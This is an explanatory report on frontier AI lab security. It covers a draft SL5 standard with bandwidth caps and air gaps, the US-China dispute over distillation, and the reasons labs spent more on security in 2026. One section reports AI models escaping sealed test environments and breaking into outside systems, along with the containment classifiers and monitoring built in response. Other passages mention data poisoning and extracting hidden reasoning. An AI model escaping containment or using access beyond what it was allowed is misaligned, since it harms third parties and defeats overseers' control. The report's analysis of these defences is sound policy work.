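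The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. The laboratory would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, employees would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs. Only people at the top level could enter protected areas without an escort, and always in pairs. Any operation on the weights would need two people's approval. These rules might have caught Ding, who hid his Chinese companies from Google, but only if someone had checked, since he could have lied on a form. The air gap would have been more dependable, because he could not have uploaded anything to his cloud account from inside it.

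Supply-chain checks guard against tampering before equipment arrives. The laboratory would test samples of AI chips, inspect important components with methods such as X-rays, and avoid depending on one supplier where it could. Thiergart and colleagues treat training data as another supply an enemy might tamper with. Text or code from outside could contain material meant to corrupt a model, so the laboratory would hold it in an isolated area until automated screening had cleared it, and people would review suspicious items.

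### How a bandwidth limit works

The enclave's other main defence is hardware at its boundary that sets a limit, which software cannot override, on how much data can leave per second. It is designed to work even when some of the other defences fail. An intruder who controlled every computer inside would still have to send the weights out through a very slow connection.

If a model's weights consist of 2 trillion numbers, called parameters, and each takes one byte, the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, a speed many offices have, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The table compares this with copying 2,000 pages of plain text, roughly the number Ding took, assuming 3,000 characters a page.

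| Outbound limit | 2 TB of weights | 2,000 pages of text (6 MB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 0.05 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 5 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 48 seconds |

The transfer times for weights assume that the thief can use the whole connection. In practice, legitimate traffic would fill part of it, and a sudden increase would attract attention. A thief who could use only one percent of a 1 Mbit/s connection without being noticed would need about fifty years. Even at full speed, the transfer would take six months, which is long enough for a newer model to make the stolen one much less valuable.

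A thief could shorten the wait by taking less data. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would cut the 185 days to 93 but make the model slightly worse. A smaller model of 100 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take about nine days to steal. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs the laboratory needs to send from the enclave.

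The draft sets no numerical limit. Each laboratory would choose its own, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The appendix lists the right thresholds as an open question. Two laboratories could therefore both follow this part of the draft even if data could leak from one a hundred times faster than from the other. A later version could set a minimum time for leaking the full weights, such as a year, and let each laboratory calculate its own speed limit from that.

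A bandwidth limit does almost nothing to protect research secrets, as the last column of the table shows. Thiergart noted that a valuable secret can be a few lines of code, which would pass through any connection fast enough for a laboratory to use. Protecting secrets therefore depends much more on vetting, on restricting who knows what, and on the outer air gap. All of these are weaker than a physical limit because researchers have to share ideas to do their jobs. The bandwidth limit wouldn't stop distillation either.

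### What this would cost a laboratory

The most obvious loss is customers, because the draft allows no publicly accessible systems on the protected network. A laboratory therefore couldn't sell access to an SL5 model as it does with models now. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a model could still serve requests at all at this level. A laboratory might keep its best model for internal research and sell a weaker one, which would make SL5 much easier to accept if internal research becomes the main source of value.

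Research inside the laboratory would also slow down. Engineers used to changing a program and running it immediately would have to wait for testing and signing whenever the program accessed the weights. The bandwidth limit would restrict how much text AI agents could send out. English text takes about four bytes per token, or word fragment, so 1 Mbit/s carries about 31,000 tokens a second. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, about 600 agents would fill the connection. A laboratory running thousands of agents would need a higher limit or would have to send less out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or having it send out only a plan for an experiment and letting a less capable model carry it out.

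Training across several sites could become impractical, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model, and one full set of updates can be as large as the model itself. At 1 Mbit/s, a single exchange would take half a year. The draft requires laboratories to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives instead. Moving a 2-terabyte drive by van in two hours averages 2.2 Gbit/s, but distributed training normally synchronises far more often than a van could make the trip. The draft gives an example of training that might survive, with one exchange a day, but describes it as speculative. A laboratory that couldn't make this work would have to find enough power and chips for its largest training runs at one site.

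The effects on hiring and productivity are harder to put a figure on. Many of the laboratories' technical staff aren't US citizens, and Thiergart considers government clearances too slow for the industry. She also thinks that restricting information as strictly as secret government programmes usually do would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. Thiergart wants laboratories to reach SL5, which makes her objections more persuasive. A laboratory that adopted all these measures alone would fall behind its competitors, which is one reason laboratories spend less on security than would be best for the country.

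### What nobody yet knows how to do

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, which is one of three problems they say could change the design. A company can ask an applicant to fill in a detailed disclosure form and can interview references, but it can't search intelligence files for the applicant's name. Their appendix adds that close monitoring of employees may not be feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

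No one has a reliable way to detect malicious material hidden in training data or other inputs. The draft tells laboratories to isolate and screen inputs, but acknowledges that the best current methods wouldn't stop a sophisticated attacker. Even an air-gapped laboratory has to import data, which an attacker could use to sabotage its models or plant instructions that make a model help an intruder.

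It is still unclear whether any long-distance connection can be safe from a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If none can, laboratories would have to move large amounts of data between sites physically, which would limit distributed training.

Certification may be nearly as important. Under the draft, a company's own security chief can approve its facilities, and the appendix includes the question of whether such self-certification means much. A company under pressure to release a model would have a strong incentive to judge itself secure.

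The Task Force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. But Thiergart and colleagues themselves cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. If either forecast is right, the models that most need this protection could exist before the buildings and chips are ready.

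## What is distillation, and why has it become a dispute between governments?

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so securing the model's weights doesn't prevent it. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation can transfer ability from an American model to a Chinese one without any chip, weights file or employee crossing a border, so it weakens controls meant to keep Chinese models behind. Chinese officials reply, correctly, that distillation is a standard technique. The two governments disagree about who may distil whose model and how the Chinese companies got access.

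### How a student model learns from a teacher

A developer sends a set of prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, keeps the good replies and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. The student reads each prompt and predicts the teacher's reply one token at a time. Training changes the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σₖ ln p(tₖ | prompt, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

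Here tₖ is the k-th token of the teacher's reply, and p is the probability the student assigned to it given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token the student gave a probability of 10 percent adds about 2.3 to the sum, while one it gave 90 percent adds about 0.1. After training on enough examples, the student also answers new prompts much as the teacher would.

A company that distils its own model can use both the teacher model's text and the probability it assigned to every possible next token, which shows the alternatives that were nearly as good. An outside customer usually sees only the text.

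A model learns more from another model's replies when they include the reasoning. Sunny Cheung, who studies Chinese military research at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, told Reuters that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer is much harder than teaching it the answer (Military Times, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, 2026). Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and distillers try to extract it even though several American companies hide or summarise it.

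The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so the developer needs both tasks and scores. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Anthropic's model, Claude, to grade answers for this purpose. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a student trained this way might surpass its teacher, whereas one that only imitates the teacher's replies generally won't.

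### A small example from Shanghai

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou et al., 2024) showed that distillation can work with little data. The team, mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wanted to reproduce the mathematical reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models. OpenAI showed users only a summary of that reasoning, so the team prompted o1 to write it out more fully. They then trained a mathematical version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on tens of thousands of the resulting solutions.

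The student solved 13 of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and o1-preview, an early o1 model, solved 12. A difference of one problem means little. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) adds that the teacher was a different model, o1-mini. That model solved 21 of the problems, well ahead of both the student and o1-preview.

In a second experiment, the team looked at subjects other than mathematics. They picked about 5,000 of the o1 answers and translated them into Chinese with another OpenAI model. They then assembled 10,750 training examples in the two languages and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model. The table gives some of its scores, out of 100, before and after this training.

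| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions (Auto-J) | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Open-ended questions (LIMA) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting sycophancy, in Chinese | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| General factual accuracy, in Chinese | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety (average of three tests) | 94.3 | 93.0 |

The examples were all mathematics, but the model also improved on open-ended questions outside mathematics. The practice of working step by step and checking its work seems to have carried over. Its factual knowledge didn't improve, and on one test it got clearly worse, which isn't surprising because worked maths problems contain few facts about other subjects.

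American officials and companies warn that distilled models lose their safeguards, but the small fall in safety only weakly supports that warning. The student model kept most of the safety training Alibaba had given it. A developer that cared less about safety could get a much worse result, but its choices would be as much a cause as the distillation.

### Why the student still needs chips

The Shanghai team needed little computing power because Alibaba had already trained the student model, Qwen2.5-72B. If that training had used 10 trillion tokens of text and each of the team's 10,750 examples were 2,000 tokens long (both round numbers for illustration), one pass through the examples would take less than one part in 400,000 of the computing power of the original training. A company without a strong model of its own would have gained little from the examples.

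Distillation saves a rival more work in the later stages of training. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, argued in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that reinforcement learning increasingly decides who stays ahead, and that distillation lets a rival extract the results of that training. The rival avoids much of the trial and error, which uses chips and researchers' time.

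Distillation also moves part of the computing onto someone else's chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an American model can answer a difficult question once and a Chinese team can then keep reusing the answer, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Anthropic says that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, and that distillation therefore strengthens the case for chip controls. The Chinese team does need such chips to train on the replies and serve the finished model, but it needs hardly any to collect the replies, because the teacher model runs on the American company's hardware.

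### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after the Chinese company's cheap R1 model had attracted attention, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The same month, Google cited an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

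Anthropic gave the most detailed account, reporting on 23 February that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic switched to that model within 24 hours.

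These totals are a poor guide to what each company gained. Huang and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with about 5,000 selected answers, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have helped it more than millions of repetitive ones helped MiniMax.

In an April memorandum, the White House also accused China of campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar. In June, Anthropic told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so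 a limit on each account's usage would not have caught them.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory (AA26-251A). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). CyberInsider reports that the agencies described campaigns since at least late 2024 involving millions of requests and billions of tokens. The agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies accuse Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also dispute DeepSeek's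 widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, which they say excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions used in a large model's initial training, so the claim is more plausible for the later stages, where a few good examples can matter a great deal, than for the whole process.

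Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, has much larger counts than the February disclosure. Of the exchanges it observed between May and July, Anthropic attributed over 151 million to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek, all from 14 days in July.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. According to Anthropic, a Moonshot customer probably affiliated with the Chinese military had uploaded surveillance data about one person, and a request relayed by DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database. If this is right, the two companies gave their customers' secrets to an American competitor. The relayed requests also make the counts of exchanges harder to interpret, because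 some exchanges served customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of those.

In October, Anthropic accused Z.AI of trying to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't verify most of the figures because they can't inspect the American companies' account records or the Chinese companies' training data. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it supports export controls. It argued in February that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls failed, since much of that progress came from American models. The advisory makes Anthropic's account more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own records.

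How much the Chinese companies benefited is less well documented than the access itself. Klein acknowledged that Anthropic couldn't measure precisely how much the Chinese models had improved, though he called the gains "substantial". Anthropic has since reported that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. That result makes large gains plausible, but it doesn't show how much any Chinese company's models improved.

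A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a simpler explanation for Z.AI's results: the company is very good at its work and has been building this line of models since 2021. Both explanations can be partly true, since using transcripts to improve a model takes skill. If distillation is the main reason, Chinese progress should slow noticeably once American companies block most of it.

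Chinese documents provide the best evidence of distillation that doesn't depend on the American companies. In November 2026, Reuters reported that its review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents showed distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. In April 2025, for instance, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan trained a smaller model on plans that GPT-4o had written for coordinating AI agents.

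In July, Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents linked to military and security institutions. In one, researchers from a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, but the new model could run entirely inside military networks.

These documents show that Chinese developers, including military ones, train models on the outputs of American models. They are much weaker evidence for the secret campaigns of 2026, because the American models in Reuters' examples are old and the researchers who used GPT-4o openly reported it.

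In January, eight Chinese government agencies published a manufacturing policy package that encourages distillation, but Reuters found no instruction in the documents to distil American models. The American agencies take a similar view, that China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but don't direct it.

### China's replies

The Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Beijing has since accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and said American companies do the same. Moonshot denies building Kimi K3 by distillation and credits its own innovations.

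Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of outputs from American models could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard method and said it was open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection, which suggests that the distinction worries at least some of them.

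American companies do use distillation. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. American researchers have also openly trained models on other companies' outputs. Huang and colleagues mention Alpaca, a set of training examples that Stanford University researchers made with an OpenAI model. But Washington objects to companies using false identities to collect outputs in bulk, against the owner's terms, not to all distillation. The Chinese comparison with American practice doesn't answer that objection.

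The American companies have more trouble answering the objection that they trained their own models on copyrighted work without permission. Artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for it. It is awkward for a company that did this to complain that others have learned from its model. It can still object to the fake accounts and the broken contract, but these are narrower complaints than the theft of American technology.

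### The law and the threatened sanctions

No American law forbids distillation as such. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's do the same unless the company gives permission. A customer who breaks the terms can lose the account and face a lawsuit, but neither is much of a threat to an anonymous reseller abroad.

It is doubtful whether trade-secret law covers distillation. *Just Security* calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets. A company will struggle to argue that answers it sells to the public are secret, though it would have a better argument about reasoning it deliberately hides. Charges of unauthorised computer access may be more suitable because the distillers used fraudulent credentials, but prosecutors could rarely enforce an indictment against someone in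 China.

Copyright gives developers even less protection against distillation. US copyright protects human authorship, and often the only human authorship behind a model's answer is the prompt. American developers also argue in court that training on copyrighted text can be fair use. They would weaken that defence if they claimed that training on their models' outputs was infringement.

*Just Security* therefore recommends starting with national-security powers. BIS would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. The president would then use emergency economic powers to cut the listed companies off from American cloud computing and to sanction the individuals and resellers involved. If the companies still didn't stop, the government would freeze their assets and bar Americans from dealing with them. Others want new legislation. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic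 and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Congress in May 2025 to criminalise intentional distillation that violates terms of service.

BIS does not appear to have put any company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-November 2026. It added Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was due to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. The administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Uren. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry can't easily replace.

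Z.AI's case also raises doubts about how much a listing would achieve. The company had been listed for well over a year when, according to the advisory, it was extracting billions of tokens from American models. A listing restricts access to goods and technology, but a distiller mainly needs accounts. A listing could still punish a company, especially one like Alibaba, which has investors and business in the United States.

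### Defences and what they cost honest users

American companies can check who opens an account. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and in February it said it had tightened verification for the educational, research and start-up accounts that distillers most often exploited. Stricter checks mean more paperwork and delay for real students and small companies. The checks also have to work against a large grey market that sells American AI services to Chinese customers, from professors to hobbyists, often at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Some resellers sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese developers, who can then train on Claude's answers without using Claude themselves.

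Companies can also look for patterns across accounts. A single request to analyse data looks harmless, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. Anthropic has built classifiers to spot such patterns and shares what it finds with other laboratories and cloud providers. Honest users can be mistaken for distillers, such as a business running the same task thousands of times or a researcher testing a model systematically.

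A company that suspects distillation can make its answers less useful for training. Anthropic at first altered Fable 5's replies to suspicious requests without telling users. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations of the model, and in June the company apologised, according to WinBuzzer (2026). It now sends such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. This lets honest users see what has happened, but distillers may find a visible safeguard easier to probe.

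Hiding the reasoning is probably the most valuable of these defences, because the reasoning is useful for training. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning before returning it to developers. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company also checks, on its newest models, that nobody has altered the earlier part of a conversation, because distillers had used such changes to expose the reasoning. Developers often make the same changes for ordinary purposes, such as shortening a long conversation or giving the model a new tool, and their software may now return errors until they rewrite it. They can choose to discard the affected reasoning instead, but the model may then produce considerably more text, which costs them more. For most of these models, Anthropic has applied the check only to accounts opened since 31 August, where it sees the most abuse.

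Anthropic reported on 12 October that its new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extract by 90 to 99 percent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The reported reduction is based only on extraction the company detects. It also covers only reasoning, and distillers can still collect ordinary answers.

Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1 percent, but the share of flagged requests that come from honest users also depends on how rare distillation is. If one request in a thousand came from a distiller and the system caught every one, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would mean that about half of the flagged requests came from honest users.

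## What has made labs and governments spend more on security?

The leading American laboratories did more security work in 2026, but outsiders can't tell how much more they spent because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish what they spend on protecting their models. Most of the evidence is about what the companies did and when, and Anthropic's account is the most detailed. The four likely causes of this extra work are fear of theft by China, commercial copying, new laws, and a series of incidents in which laboratories' own AI models broke into outside systems.

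### Anthropic's security push

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

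Anthropic gives three reasons for spending more on security. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more autonomous agents than its access controls and monitoring were built for, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly. Anthropic doesn't mention China. A Chinese intelligence agency is an obvious example of a well-resourced attacker, but the other two reasons would apply even to a company with no foreign rival.

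The move began more than three months before Anthropic knew about its models' break-ins, which came to light in July, but press coverage made it look like a response to them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* both presented it as something the company was doing at the end of August.

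The number of engineers, 150, is the closest thing to a public spending figure. If we assume each cost the company $1 million a year, three months of their work would have cost about $38 million, and the product delays may have cost more.

This work has reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing connections by default, and its internal services check each other's identity before they communicate. These measures would hinder a foreign spy, a dishonest employee or a runaway AI agent, so even Anthropic's financial records wouldn't show how much of the spending was due to China.

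### Theft by states and copying by competitors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly named Chinese industrial espionage as a main concern, according to Arnold. But Anthropic designed its main security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to its February 2026 Risk Report. The standard does not cover states that can develop new methods of attack, and Anthropic says in the report that stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made.

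The ASL-3 standard also excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. Anthropic defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. They are the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic at first excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state, but it widened the exclusion in May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into effect. It said the standard mainly addressed chemical and biological weapons, and that people seeking such weapons were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. This is reasonable for those weapons, but a rival state would have many other uses for a stolen model.

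Anthropic may still be worried about states even though it leaves them out. The economics of security spending suggests that a company may spend little on stopping an attacker it expects to get in anyway.

Concern about states is clearer in Anthropic's research on extreme security, which focuses on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. One project tests how researchers could work on computers isolated from outside networks. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase's deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary defences first. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and was measuring how much they slowed people down, but it had done little work on physical security to match. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

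Anthropic expects to complete most of its wider list of security improvements by July 2027. It also thinks its AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027. Such a model is the kind a state would have most reason to steal, and it could arrive months before the security improvements are finished.

Commercial copying probably explains more of the work against distillation. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect models at its lower security level, ASL-2, from distillation attacks, because those models weren't yet dangerous enough to need it. By 2026 it was encrypting Claude's reasoning and banning tens of thousands of accounts. The scale of the copying accounts for some of that change, and more capable models may too. The companies Anthropic accuses are Chinese, so this cause overlaps with the rivalry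 between the two countries, but Anthropic would have lost business to an American copier too.

### When the models broke in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in its own tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

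These incidents led directly to new security work. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier reinforcement learning. It built a classifier that detects a model trying to escape, blocks the action and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to keep models off the internet by default, check before every test that the environment is sealed, and monitor each run in real time. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks.

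The cause here is much clearer than for the April push, and it has nothing to do with China. But most of this work was meant to contain models rather than prevent theft. Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the three incidents, because they happened in another organisation's test environment that had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. The new controls may still help against theft, since an environment with no outside connection is harder to steal from.

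The incidents also gave Anthropic a reason to keep spending on containment. Anthropic acknowledged in its later assessment that its pre-release checks hadn't warned it of misbehaviour this severe, and a company that can't reliably predict what its models will do has to rely more on containing and monitoring them.

### Legal duties

New laws explain little of the increase so far. Anthropic published a long list of planned security controls in October 2024, before any of the three main sets of rules below took effect. The list included fake model weights to bait intruders and regular searches for listening devices.

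In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety and security chapter must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders and any others they expect. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it can only have influenced preparations.

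When Anthropic (2026) introduced the current version of its own voluntary policy, it said that such policies had themselves helped inform these laws.

None of the three requires a company to be able to stop a state attacker. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, far less than the $2 billion loss from theft in this report's invented example, so the fine alone would hardly change what a laboratory spends. The law may mainly make it harder for a company to ignore its own promises, though the company can still change them if it publishes the new version and explains why.

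### What the laboratories promise

| Company | Main promise on weight security | Attackers it aims to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Most non-state attackers; excludes state programmes that target it and sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI | Security controls for models it rates "High" for dangerous capabilities | No RAND level set |
| Google DeepMind | Security recommendations that rise with a model's capabilities | Those at RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model |

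Anthropic's controls include weaker versions of ideas in the draft SL5 standard. The company limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and allows only approved software on staff computers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends that the whole industry adopt security of roughly SL4 for models that could replace leading weapons experts or automate AI research, but Anthropic says it can't commit to doing so alone.

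OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for layered defences, restricted access and independent security audits. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend about SL2 security for models with dangerous cyber or weapons abilities, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Google warns that one company's precautions do much less good if others don't adopt them.

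Outsiders have checked little of this. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that the board consults on the policy, can also request a review, which may stay private. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its defences work. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined one part of the February report, but not the part on weight security. METR also reviewed OpenAI's July incident, but that review did not test whether a thief could take OpenAI's weights.

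In August, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This gap shows why outside checks matter. If a publicly announced safeguard could be missing for eleven months, a weakness in the company's secret defences could last at least as long.

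### The dropped pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stronger public commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic pledged "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety and security measures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause development if those measures weren't ready.

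Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaced the general pledge with public goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic still commits to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risks are contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its close competitors have strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

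Neither commitment covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is when labs are most tempted to skip precautions. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic explains the change mainly as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It gives three other reasons: its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For the last reason, it cites RAND's view that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

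This is good evidence that competition can weaken a promise, because Anthropic says so itself. It is weaker evidence about China, because the explanation applies equally to American competitors and Anthropic doesn't say which worried it more. Its safety roadmap says it wants rules that don't slow democracies relative to autocracies, so the international rivalry was probably part of its thinking.

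People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the employee who led the rewrite acknowledges that the company had let people believe it was bound to pause, but adds that the policy had always allowed for changes if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong says that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If so, outsiders have less reason to trust the company's remaining commitments.

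Anthropic kept investing in security after it dropped the pledge. It began its April push less than two months later and paused some training in the summer. The company chose to do this work when it saw the need, but it no longer had a general commitment to stop if its protections were inadequate.

### What Washington has asked for

The rivalry with China is a more explicit motive for the American government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and for agencies to help companies protect their AI from hackers and insiders. But the government also used the rivalry to argue for removing regulation that might slow American companies, and the plan doesn't require laboratories to meet any particular level of security.

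Congress has gone further on AI that the government buys. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys. Labs that want defence contracts would have a reason to comply, but the framework wouldn't by itself bind labs without them. Arnold supports a separate proposal, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a playbook for protecting the most sensitive AI systems, including plans for when defences fail.

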